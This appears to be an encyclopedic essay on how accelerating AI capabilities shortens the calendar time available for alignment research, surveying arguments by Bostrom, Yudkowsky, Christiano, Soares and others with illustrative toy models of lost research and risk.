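# Lost serial time for alignment research as a cost of accelerating AI

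## What serial time means and why it matters for accelerated AI

Serial time is the calendar time a piece of work takes, however many people help, because some steps must wait for the results of others. It matters in AI safety because some AI work, including work meant to improve safety, makes powerful systems arrive sooner. If those systems are dangerous, researchers have less time to make them safe. The harm depends on what safety researchers would have achieved in the lost time, and on whether more people or money could make up for it.

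### Basic terms

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A family that hires a carer for an elderly parent has a similar problem, because they need her to look after the parent properly even when nobody else is in the room. "Safety research" is a broader term that also covers evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves) and the monitoring of systems in use. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. It is like a nursing course that qualifies the carer to give injections, which makes her more useful but also means she could do more harm if the family has misjudged her.

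A single project often does both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes a chatbot better at doing what its users want. It also makes the chatbot a more attractive product, which may draw money into building stronger models.

The deadline is the date when unaligned AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe. A town below a swollen river faces a similar deadline, because a levee helps only if it is finished before the flood. Nobody knows the date for AI, and a single date is a simplification because the danger may build up over several generations of systems. A time shift is how much earlier an action makes the deadline. If the town expects the flood on the 30th, but a dam operator upstream opens the gates and it comes on the 20th, the time shift is ten days.

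Some of the town's work is parallel labour, which many people can divide up and do at once. Twice as many volunteers fill the sandbags in about half the time. A concrete wall takes serial time, because each layer has to harden before the builders can add the next, and extra volunteers do not make concrete harden faster. Soares (2022), *A note about differential technological development*, set off much of the recent argument on this subject. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter used a version of the familiar saying that nine people cannot produce a baby in one month. Another participant distinguished calendar years from researcher-years. A hundred people working for a year supply a hundred researcher-years, but only one calendar year.

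Most research mixes parallel and serial work. Researchers can ask a model ten thousand test questions at once, but they can't design an experiment that depends on the answers until they have those answers.

### What a time shift costs

Suppose a developer finds a better training method and the deadline moves forward by some weeks. Safety researchers lose those weeks. The developer's contribution to risk, on this account, is a product of two factors:

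added risk = time shift × value of a unit of time

The second factor is how much one more week or month of safety research would have lowered the probability of catastrophe. To use invented numbers, if a month of research lowers that probability by 0.2 percentage points, a shift of half a month adds 0.1 points. Multiplying the two factors works for small shifts, but over several years the value of a month of research varies too much to use a single figure.

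Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, applied both factors to his own record. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days. He also put a low value on each lost week, because few people were doing work that reduced the risk in any given week of 2018, so the product of the two factors is small.

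Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, disputed the first factor. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT affected the industry as much as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research would have. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had mainly drawn attention to progress people had overlooked, and that they would have noticed it soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

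The two men disagreed about what investors and rival companies would have done otherwise, not about how useful a week of safety research is. Estimating the time shift is a separate problem that depends on evidence about competition, funding and who would have made the same discovery a little later. An account of the harm from lost time can take the shift as an input. Someone who believes a project moved the deadline by three days and someone who believes it was three weeks can use the same estimate of harm per day, provided they agree on which days were lost.

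### From the order of inventions to the length of the calendar

The oldest part of the idea concerns the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that governments can seldom stop a technology with large commercial potential by banning it, but that people have some influence over how fast different technologies develop and which comes first. He used the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines.

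Bostrom classified superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a technology to hasten. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other risks. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and points out that well-informed people often disagree about such classifications. For example, a missile shield looks defensive, but it may make its owner more willing to strike first.

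Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shifted attention from the order of inventions to the amount of time before the deadline. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he tentatively argued that they do ("FAI", or "Friendly AI", is what most researchers now call aligned AI). He expected safe AI to need a longer series of insights, each building on the last, than unsafe AI would, so he wished for a deadline in 2055 rather than 2035. He worried about whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to speed up the economy, but he did not propose that anyone try to slow it. Katja Grace, a researcher who later led the forecasting group AI Impacts, took up the argument the same month in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013). In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano objected that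 the conclusion depended on a long list of claims all being true.

In 2022 the dispute moved from whole economies to individual research projects and companies. Soares, then head of MIRI, criticized colleagues who defended work that advanced capabilities by saying it advanced alignment more. He thought most such work did net harm because serial research was the bottleneck. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), which Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote drawing on Soares's notes, applied the same judgment to OpenAI, DeepMind and other leading developers. In *Endgame safety for AGI* (2023), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes also argued against hurrying to the final stage of AI development in order to start on its safety problems. He compared this to having all the safety researchers hibernate for some years and then resume work. A commenter objected that hardly anyone holds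 so crude a view, and Byrnes added a fuller account of more sensible related views, citing Kaj Sotala and Rohin Shah. The AI company Conjecture replied directly to Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) and rejected the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work.

Christiano was the most prominent defender of the other side. He held that RLHF had been worth doing, that faster progress early on would make later progress slower, and that most useful safety work would happen close to the deadline anyway.

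Other writers concluded that if losing a month of research time does harm, gaining a month is valuable. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez (2022), in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, recommended that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers turn to work that delays the deadline, about two to three times the share they thought was already doing it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction had dismissed slowing AI without much thought. One opposing view she collected was that safety work done far in advance is nearly useless. If so, a delay that only adds early months gains little.

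Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that time will still matter when AI systems do most of the alignment research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a formal model to calculate how long people now alive should want to wait for safer AI, given that about 170,000 of them die every day from causes that superintelligence might remove. The longest delays are worthwhile when safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the danger too little to justify the deaths, unless the initial danger is extreme. The model thus weighs the value of a month of safety research against the benefits of early AI, which the cost of lost time does not include.

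### When a project helps safety more than capabilities

The defence that Soares attacked is appealing because it resembles differential technological development. It would be sound if all that mattered were the amount of labour spent on safety relative to capabilities.

Even on those terms, the calculation must count the time lost by everyone in the field. Larsen and colleagues made the same point about delay, observing that an extra year goes to the whole alignment community, including its very best researchers. In November 2022, Linch, a commenter on their essay, put the number of alignment researchers at perhaps 300. At that size, one month amounts to 25 researcher-years, so a project that brought the deadline forward by a month would have had to produce more than 25 researcher-years of useful safety work just to replace the lost hours.

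Making up the lost hours of research may not be enough. Suppose safety requires 60 researcher-years of testing, which any number of people can share, and three year-long experiments, each designed from the results of the last. The deadline is 38 months away. A project supplies 20 of the 60 researcher-years but brings the deadline forward by three months. Counting only labour, this is a good trade, because the project does a third of the testing and uses up less than a tenth of the time. But while new staff could finish the testing, the experiments take 36 months however many people work on them, and only 35 months remain.

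The same project would be a good one if the deadline were six years off, since the experiments would finish with time to spare. If the deadline were two years off, the experiments would come too late even without the lost months. In practice, nobody knows when the deadline will fall or how long the experiments will take, so losing the last three months before the deadline means losing the chance that the final result would arrive in those months. A lost month therefore lowers the chance of finishing in time, although in any one possible future it either decides the outcome or changes nothing.

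If calendar time is the scarce resource, a project should be judged by comparing how many months it cuts from the chain of dependent steps with how many months it brings the deadline forward. A project that made one of the three experiments unnecessary would save twelve months and lose three. Soares was more accepting of theoretical research that might incidentally advance capabilities, partly because he thought its contribution to alignment was serial in this sense.

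Time can also matter for reasons outside research. Wei Dai, another participant in the 2013 discussion under Yudkowsky's post, imagined that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI 2,000, and that the world puts ten units a year into unsafe AI and one into safe AI. Without economic growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If growth raises both efforts by 5 percent a year, it arrives after about 35. The ratio of effort is ten to one in both scenarios, so comparing only the ratios would show no difference. But the scenario with growth has about 65 fewer years in which a change of policy or an influx of new people might have altered the ratio.

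Some researchers have since tried to save the defence by being more selective about which capabilities to advance. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on LessWrong, discusses proposals to make AI systems better at the kinds of thinking that alignment needs most, such as the conceptual reasoning found in philosophy. This could shorten the chain of serial steps. The main objection, which the essay also gives, is that alignment and capabilities research are often held up by the lack of the same abilities, so an advance that helps alignment may also speed up capabilities research and bring the deadline closer.

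## How to count the safety research lost when advanced AI arrives sooner

How much safety research is lost when AI arrives sooner depends on which months are lost. If AI arrives two months early, safety researchers may lose two months of the kind of work they do today, or two months of the work they would have done just before the deadline, when they might get several times as much done. The derivation below does not come from any of the writers discussed so far, and its numbers are invented, but it helps show where those writers disagree.

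### Which months disappear

Let r(t) be the safety research rate in month t, and T the deadline. The progress that researchers make by the deadline is the sum of the monthly rates:

total progress = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

One unit is the progress the field now makes in a month. Suppose the deadline is 36 months away. Researchers make 1 unit of progress a month for 24 months, then 3 units a month for the last 12. That gives 24 + 36 = 60 units.

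Sometime in the first 24 months, a company finds a better training method, and the deadline moves from month 36 to month 34. The amount of safety research lost depends on why the rate was going to triple.

It may triple because of the date. Perhaps a large group of doctoral students graduates at the end of month 24. Faster AI development doesn't make them graduate any sooner, so they now have ten months to work before the deadline instead of twelve. The total falls to 24 + 30 = 54 units. In this calendar case, a shift of d months removes the last d months before the deadline:

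loss ≈ r(T) × d

The timing of the acceleration makes no difference. A discovery would take away months 35 and 36 whether it came in month 3 or month 30.

The rate may instead triple because AI has become more capable. Some research has to wait for models that are worth studying or that can help with the work, and governments may act only after a model has alarmed the public. If the stronger models arrive in month 22, the higher rate arrives with them. Researchers then have 22 months at 1 unit and still have a full 12 months at 3 units, which makes 58. In this capability case, the shift removes months from whatever stage of AI development the company sped up:

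loss ≈ r(now) × d

Here "now" means the time of the acceleration. If the company finds its method after the stronger models have arrived, it shortens the productive stage. Researchers then get 24 months at 1 unit a month and 10 months at 3 units a month. They lose 6 units whichever explanation is right.

| When the two-month shift happens | Loss in the calendar case | Loss in the capability case |
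|---|---|---|
| During the first 24 months | 6 units | 2 units |
| During the last 12 months | 6 units | 6 units |

Christiano's low value for a lost week of 2018, when few people were working to reduce AI risk, relies on the capability case. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he imagined a "ChatGPT-style wakeup", the moment when many more people start to take AI seriously, coming a week early. If everything after the wakeup also comes a week sooner, the world loses a week from the period when few people were working on the problem. In the calendar case, the researchers of 2018 do the work they would have done anyway, and their successors lose the last week before the deadline.

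Bostrom also builds the capability case into his model of when to launch superintelligence. He divides the future into phases, each with its own rate of safety progress. Progress is moderate until systems exist that are ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It then becomes very fast for some weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Speeding up the early phase removes only months of moderate progress, and the fast phase starts sooner but lasts just as long. In several of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to hurry through the early phase and pause once the systems exist. That plan would be worse if fast progress also required trained people and working institutions, which might not be ready.

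In practice, the rate probably depends on both the date and the technology. The causes can be sorted by whether they would come on the same date if AI developed faster. A student would still graduate on the same date, but an AI research assistant would arrive sooner. Suppose that new graduates raise the field's output by half from month 24, and that stronger models double it whenever they arrive. Together they triple it, as before. If the models come two months early, researchers spend those two months with the stronger models but without the new graduates, making 2 units a month. The total is 22 + 4 + 30 = 56 units, so the loss is 4 units, halfway between the two pure cases.

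The same arithmetic applies to delays. *Slowing AI*, an online essay, notes that people often assert that time is worth more during "crunch time", the period shortly before developers deploy the critical models. It asks how gaining time now trades off against gaining time later. In the calendar case, the timing of a delay doesn't matter, because a month's delay always adds a month at the end. In the capability case, a month's delay today adds 1 unit and a month's delay after the stronger models arrive adds 3, so people who can win only one delay should save it until then. The essay also lists paying the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a model safe, as a use of time. Developers can do that only once they have the model that needs aligning.

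Both formulas are approximations for small shifts. In the calendar case, an 18-month shift would remove all 12 productive months and 6 earlier ones, a loss of 42 units, but r(T) × d gives 54. The formulas also leave out payback, the possibility that faster progress now makes later progress slower.

Adding up the months also assumes that old research keeps its value. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes that research loses value over time, because work on today's models may not apply to later ones. Cook's best guess is a loss of about 3 percent a year, with a plausible range from 1 to 20 percent. At 3 percent, a result produced two years before the deadline keeps about 94 percent of its value. At 20 percent it keeps about 64 percent, so losing early months would matter noticeably less in the capability case.

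### From lost research to added risk

A unit of research matters only as far as it changes the chance that AI turns out safe. The simplest assumption is that safety requires a threshold amount of research, say 57 units. Without any shift, researchers reach 60 and succeed. An early two-month shift leaves them with 58 units in the capability case, which is still enough, but only 54 in the calendar case, so they fail. If the threshold were 50, they would succeed in either case, and if it were 70, they would fail even without the shift.

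Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, used a threshold in a model of how fast donors should spend on AI safety. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, humanity survives if donors have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, and dies out if they haven't. The donors don't know how much is enough, so the model gives the required amount a log-normal distribution, which leaves some chance that it is many times larger than the median. The probability of survival therefore rises smoothly with the amount of research. Falling from 60 units to 54 lowers it by the probability that the required amount lies between 54 and 60.

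Cook and Corlouer assume a smooth curve from the start. They measure how prepared the world is by combining safety research with influence over AI developers, and they use a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S is the level of preparedness, S₀ is the level that gives even odds, and l sets how steep the curve is. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table below applies it to the 60-unit example, assuming that preparedness consists only of research and that l is 0.1.

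| Units needed for even odds | Chance with 60 units | Chance with 58 units | Chance with 54 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (easy) | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 60 (close) | 50.0% | 45.0% | 35.4% |
| 100 (hard) | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Losing 6 units of research lowers the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points if safety is easy, because researchers were almost sure to succeed, and by 0.8 points if it is hard, because they were almost sure to fail. If the race is close, the chance falls by nearly 15 points. If the three rows are equally likely, the average drop is 5.6 points, and almost nine tenths of that comes from the middle row, the close race. So people who agree about the research rate and the time shift can still put very different values on a month if they disagree about how likely a close race is.

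In Bostrom's model, each year of work removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk remains, so an extra month reduces risk most when the risk is highest. If the fraction is 20 percent a year, one month removes about 1.8 percent of the remaining risk. That is about 1.7 percentage points when the risk is 90 percent, and about 0.2 when it is 10 percent. The choice between this model and the logistic curve matters most to pessimists, because on the logistic curve a field that is very far from success gains almost nothing from another month.

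Which curve is more accurate depends on whether partial solutions help. Bostrom's would fit if safety measures worked like smoke detectors, with each extra one catching some of the fires the others miss. The flat start of the logistic curve would fit better if several separate problems all had to be solved. If researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving each of four problems, their chance of solving all four is only about 6 percent. Raising each chance to 55 percent brings the chance of solving all four to about 9 percent, while raising each from 90 to 95 percent brings it from about 66 to 81 percent. The same improvement on each problem therefore helps about five times as much when the chances are already high. Nobody has data to settle this, since nobody has yet tried to align a superintelligent system.

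Carlsmith describes a stricter condition, in which developers need enough time at every stage to make sure that the AI they build at the next stage won't destroy humanity. Under this condition, a large total by the final deadline is not enough. Suppose that surviving the arrival of the stronger models in the 60-unit example takes 23 units of research. On the original schedule, researchers have 24 by then. If the models arrive two months early, researchers have only 22, and they don't survive to do the productive year of research that would have followed. This happens in both the calendar case and the capability case. If danger arrives before the last stage, losing an early month may decide the outcome even when it reduces the total only slightly.

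### Whether money can replace the lost months

Funders who notice that AGI is coming sooner might spend faster. The recommended spending rate in Dickens's model rises from at most about 3 percent of the available money per year, when the median date for AGI is around 2050, to 5 percent a year for the first decade when the median is only ten years away. The higher rate makes up for only part of the lost time.

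The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, which Dickens lists among its unrealistic simplifications. If that were true, research would take no serial time. Donors who knew the deadline could buy all the research they needed the day before, and an extra month would help them only by letting their investments grow.

Cook and Corlouer allow for diminishing returns. Cook's best guess is that doubling research spending in a given year increases the amount of new research by only 23 percent. In the 60-unit example, the field would have to work 1.2 times as fast to fit the last 12 months of research into 10. By that estimate, it would need to spend about 84 percent more per month, or about 53 percent more in total, to produce the same amount of research. Even this assumes that money can speed up every part of the work.

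Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm" to the model, a moment after which funders know exactly when AGI will come. When funders had six months' warning and spent a tenth of their money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36 percent. With a year's warning and a fifth of their money, it rose by 56 percent. The last months before AGI are therefore worth more if people can recognize them, and an acceleration that removes them does more harm.

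Neither spending model directly calculates the harm from an acceleration, because both assume that donors cannot change the date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer expected that allowing for delay would make little difference if AGI was close, because they thought funders had little power to postpone it.

### How large the shifts might be

The most detailed public guesses about the size of a time shift come from the 2023 exchange between Christiano and Habryka, who worked together to estimate the shift from the release of ChatGPT. That release was a bigger event than the early work to which Christiano attributed a shift of a few days.

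Habryka guessed that the world invested between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, including internal spending at companies such as Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment, which would be an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was probably willing to accept that figure as a share of such a large total. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks if it lasted, and by less than a week if it happened in only one year. Overall, he thought that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT.

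Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment did, so he thought each dollar might have three to five times the effect. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Another commenter thought the investment totals were inflated and that $50 billion was more likely for the major companies in 2023. If so, $10 billion would be a much larger share of the total, but it would also be less likely that one product had attracted that much.

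None of these numbers is based on measurement, but they show how the size of the shift and the research rate combine to determine the research lost. In the 60-unit example, one week at the early rate is worth about 0.2 units, and 16 weeks at the late rate are worth about 11. Most of that gap comes from the size of the shift, which varies sixteenfold, while the research rate varies only threefold. If the last months were twenty times as productive as the early ones, the choice between the calendar case and the capability case would matter more than the disagreement between Christiano and Habryka.

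Lost time can also be converted roughly into added risk. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent with almost no dedicated effort. Spread evenly over ten years, the difference is a little under 0.6 percentage points a month. At that rate, losing Christiano's one to four weeks would add between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of risk, and losing Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks would add between 1 and 2. These figures are probably too high, since the plans differ in political will and effort as well as in time.

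Recent proposals involve much longer periods. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The plan would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the 60-unit example, stretching the final year to ten years would add 324 units if researchers kept making 3 units of progress a month. But Bostrom expects safety progress to slow again after the first year or so with the real system, once researchers have solved the easier problems. If the rate fell back to 1 unit a month after the first year, the other nine years would add 108 units.

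## The argument that alignment depends on long serial chains of research

In the 60-unit example, researchers who work faster can make up for a lost month. If alignment depended on a long serial chain of research, they couldn't, and a month would be worth more than the number of researchers suggests. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that alignment does depend on such a chain, and Soares argued the same in 2022. Neither had a measurement of the chain's length, and some of their critics doubt that there is one long chain.

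### Why safe AI might need more serial work than unsafe AI

Yudkowsky guessed that the most likely reason attempts to build safe AI would fail was the serial depth of the research. Researchers would need a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI could keep its original goals each time it rewrote its own code. They might also fail to work out how to give it the right goals in the first place. He expected this work to be mathematical and to depend on insights. The builders of an unsafe AI can do without such a theory, because they can combine many pieces that happen to work and use more computing power to make up for some of what they don't understand.

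Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers. On this account, both safe and unsafe AI projects get them, but the unsafe projects make better use of them. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a richer world would have more donors and geniuses for safety research. He answered that the rest of the AI field, which was mostly working toward unsafe AI, would also have more of both.

A commenter suggested testing whether work is serial by asking whether you would rather have two copies of yourself work on it for six months or one work on it for a year. You would choose the two copies if the work is parallel and the full year if it is serial. The commenter suspected that people think their own work is more serial than it is, and other people's more parallel. If so, alignment researchers would tend to overestimate how long a serial chain their own research requires.

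The part of the forecast that concerns unsafe AI has held up fairly well, since developers built today's large language models with enormous computing power and no theory of minds. But this doesn't show that safe AI needs such a theory.

Christiano objected that the conclusion required five separate claims to be true. He gave none of them better than even odds and put the chance that all five were true below 1 percent. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds.

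| Claim, as Christiano listed them | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is safe or unsafe matters most for the future | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| It will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has begun | The argument does not need this |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty in finding that theory is its serial depth | See above |
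| A 1 percent boost to the economy noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better in favour |

These odds multiply to a probability of roughly 50 to 66 percent. Yudkowsky thought Christiano had reached such a low figure by splitting one simple idea into many parts. He wrote that anyone could make the moon landing look impossible in the same way, by listing everything that supposedly had to go right and leaving out the alternative routes. Christiano replied that a detailed story about the future is less likely than its denial, because it can fail in many ways. A commenter who looked into the psychological research found that people give higher probabilities when a question spells out the alternatives, such as heart disease and cancer instead of "natural causes", but that none of the experiments tested quite the mistake Yudkowsky had in mind.

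Christiano was also asking how large the effect was, while Yudkowsky was asking whether it was good or bad. Christiano guessed that even if all five claims were true, one year of 1 percent higher productivity would make the future only about 0.002 percent worse, and he expected the effect of growth on the risk of war to be far larger. Yudkowsky needed only to show that safe AI was more likely than unsafe AI to be the serial problem, and he admitted that growth might have enough other benefits to reverse his answer.

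Much of this dispute doesn't affect how much harm a lost month does, because the harm is the same whether or not economic growth caused the loss. The harm does depend on the two claims about theory and serial depth, and even Yudkowsky's odds on those imply a probability of only 67 to 80 percent.

Christiano disputed these two claims with an analogy. Suppose a dam is safe only if its engineers understand the theory before they build it. It doesn't follow that hiring more engineers makes them less likely to understand it in time. He also pointed out that AI might not depend on one deep theory. Perhaps there are several ways to build it, some safe and some not, and researchers only have to find out which are safe, a task extra people could help with.

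Wei Dai doubted that the theory of self-improvement was the hardest part. If researchers found a general enough way to transfer values from people to an AI, the AI could build a completely new successor and pass the values on the same way, so nobody would need a theory of how one design stays stable through endless rewriting. But he thought transferring values was more of a philosophical problem, and that the world had far less untapped talent for philosophy than for technical work. If he was right, the field might struggle to speed up even the work that could be divided among people, because it couldn't find enough people able to do it.

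### Whether institutions or growth can shorten the chain

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, replied that societies already have ways to make serial work more parallel, such as peer review, which lets mathematicians trust and use a result without working it out again. He credited such institutions with helping mathematicians explore new areas as quickly as they have, and concluded that extra people would be only slightly less useful to safety research than if the work divided easily. He also expected richer societies to spend proportionally more on work that doesn't pay in the short term, which would favour safety research over the rest of AI.

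Yudkowsky imagined a secret government project modeled on the Manhattan Project, with thousands of researchers and run by officials who understood the danger. It would let more people work on safe AI at once without leaking ideas that could help others build unsafe AI. But he thought it might not reduce the serial depth of the research, and he regarded it as politically impossible.

Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that growth has the opposite effect on parallel work from the one he described. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence the work that several would otherwise have done, each starting without the previous one's knowledge. Her examples included driverless cars and better coffee cup lids, which leave people more time to think.

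An invented example shows when freeing researchers' time helps. A researcher who works six hours a day, 250 days a year, needs eight years to complete a chain of 12,000 hours of thought. If growth frees another hour each day, she needs a little under seven. She still finishes in time if the same growth brings the deadline forward from eight years to seven, but not if it brings it forward to six.

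Grace's reply is much weaker when the deadline comes sooner because of one company's discovery. A better training method may leave less time without giving alignment researchers any extra hours. They would gain only if the stronger models helped with alignment research.

Few people have written about whether safety research is harder to do in parallel than other AI research. In the 2020 thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, someone who found the claim intuitive asked for an article that explained it. One reply pointed to Yudkowsky's post, and another to a podcast interview in which Christiano seems to reject the claim.

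### A toy model with a 25-year chain

Soares illustrated the idea in his 2022 essay by supposing that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them in five years. More realistically, he suggested, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years divide into four pieces, which four people could work on at the same time, but each piece would take at least 25 years.

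If AGI is 26 years away, the research can finish with one year to spare. Suppose a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. Only 24 years remain, so the four long pieces are unfinished when AGI arrives. Soares called a shift like this a death sentence, even with all the parallel work done.

Soares expected some pieces to take so long because researchers may not yet have the right concepts. He doubted that anyone could produce something like Einstein's general theory of relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without several years of concentrated and largely solitary thought. Sometimes one person's effort isn't enough. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, a field often forms around slightly wrong concepts. Its first generation develops the technical tools, and the next learns them while young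 enough to see the problem differently and replace the concepts. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year rush won't be enough, however many people join it. Soares thought even 25 years was fast for that kind of change.

One of his examples of parallel work was many researchers studying the first artificial mind, each observing how it behaves and what it seems to be thinking. His main examples of serial work were developing a theory of minds or a theory of optimization, meaning how a system searches for ways to reach a goal. He placed much current research between the two. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, involves both. Thousands of people could examine different parts of a network at once, but as a commenter observed, they first need a good way to interpret that type of network, and finding one may take a series of discoveries.

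Soares also imagined a conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher who expected safety work to speed up at the end, when the best minds would want to study the dangerous system and there would be plenty of money. Soares replied that this would add many researcher-years but hardly any calendar years. He expected at most a handful of years between the first weak AGI and the point of no return.

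One reader objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, while engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment had not reached the engineering stage, because researchers did not yet know what a solution would look like. Once they did, thousands of engineers could help build it. Another commenter pointed out that researchers may need results from parallel work to learn which serial problem to pursue. A few hundred quick experiments might keep a theorist from spending ten years on the wrong problem.

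The model also leaves out how capabilities researchers get to AGI. A commenter asked whether capabilities research also has a serial part. If it does, a project that adds only to the parallel part may hardly move the deadline. The commenter guessed that Soares expected developers to need few new insights, in which case almost any extra work on capabilities could bring the deadline closer.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

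In 2023 Soares gave another reason to expect a long chain. He wrote that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that making a team four times as large doesn't cut the time it needs to about a quarter. He observed that each talented newcomer with a vision of how to solve the problem starts a new line of research. He said that Yudkowsky and Christiano don't speed each other up, and that later arrivals haven't sped up either of them. Soares guessed that assistants and like-minded colleagues might make one such researcher twice as fast. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, and none had worked.

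Even perfect cooperation would help only if the work divides into useful parts. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that two teams that write the same paper produce hardly more than one. The returns to extra researchers therefore depend on how many different tasks they can do at once and then combine. Soares thought alignment was too poorly understood for anyone to divide it up this way.

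In the simplest version of his argument, every leading researcher's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years, so adding ten more researchers would save no time. He acknowledged that real approaches differ in length, which changes the result somewhat. Suppose each approach is equally likely to take any length of time between 20 and 40 years, and all the researchers start today. The first success comes after an average of 30 years with one researcher, 24 with four, and 21 with nineteen. The first few additional researchers save several years, but the average can't fall below 20 however many are added.

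Newcomers help in another way if most approaches fail. If each approach has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten independent researchers succeeds is about 65 percent. A larger field may therefore be much more likely to find a solution without finding it much sooner.

Some readers blamed the lack of stacking on the subject. Nobody knows which direction is right, they argued, so it makes sense for people to explore different ones, and the next generation can build on what they find. Others partly blamed the culture of the alignment community, which had not built on existing work such as neuroscientist Karl Friston's. If the problem is cultural, better institutions might solve it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a thread responding to Soares's 2022 essay, invited readers to collect techniques for dividing up deep theoretical work.

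Another reader agreed with Soares and estimated that intellectually demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature. He couldn't think of any group that had sped this up. Someone else asked whether anybody had estimated what share of alignment research is serial, and nobody offered a number. Soares's evidence is his own experience with a small field and a few examples from the history of science. That makes it plausible that new leaders don't halve the time, but it gives little reason to choose 30 years over 10.

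### When nobody knows the length of the chain

Soares chose the figures of 25 and 26 years to make his point clearly, and they produce an extreme result. Because they leave one year to spare, a time shift of up to a year does no harm, but a shift even a day longer makes failure certain.

Let L be the unknown length of the chain, measured from today, and T the deadline, as before. Suppose that everyone finishes the parallel work in time, so that alignment succeeds if L is no longer than T. A shift of d then makes the difference only if the chain would have ended during the time that was lost:

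added risk = probability that L lies between T − d and T

For example, suppose that L could be anything up to 40 years, with every month equally likely. Forty years is 480 months, so each lost month adds 1/480, or about 0.21 percentage points, to the risk. Losing two of Soares's 26 years then lowers the chance of success from 65 to 60 percent, whereas in his model the same loss lowers it from 100 percent to zero.

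The result depends on how much probability lies close to the deadline. The table below assumes that the deadline is ten years away.

| Belief about the length of the chain | Added risk from losing the last month |
|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 40 years | 0.21 points |
| Anywhere from 0 to 5 years | 0 |
| Anywhere from 30 to 70 years | 0 |
| Anywhere from 8 to 12 years | 2.1 points |

If the chain is shorter than five years, researchers finish it long before the deadline. Any remaining danger comes from unfinished parallel work, and a project that did all of that work would be well worth bringing the deadline slightly closer. If the chain takes at least 30 years, researchers will fail anyway, and losing another month makes no difference. People who are sure of this have little reason to fight over weeks, because they need a delay of decades.

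Soares's own position is less bleak. In a footnote he wrote that for researchers to have decades, AGI would have to arrive later than his median estimate, but that if humanity does succeed, he expects it to have had more time. On this view, months matter mainly in futures where AGI comes late. For example, someone might give a 30 percent chance to a short chain of research, a 40 percent chance to a hopelessly long one, and spread the other 30 percent evenly over 20 years around the deadline. Losing a month would then lower the chance of success by about 0.13 percentage points.

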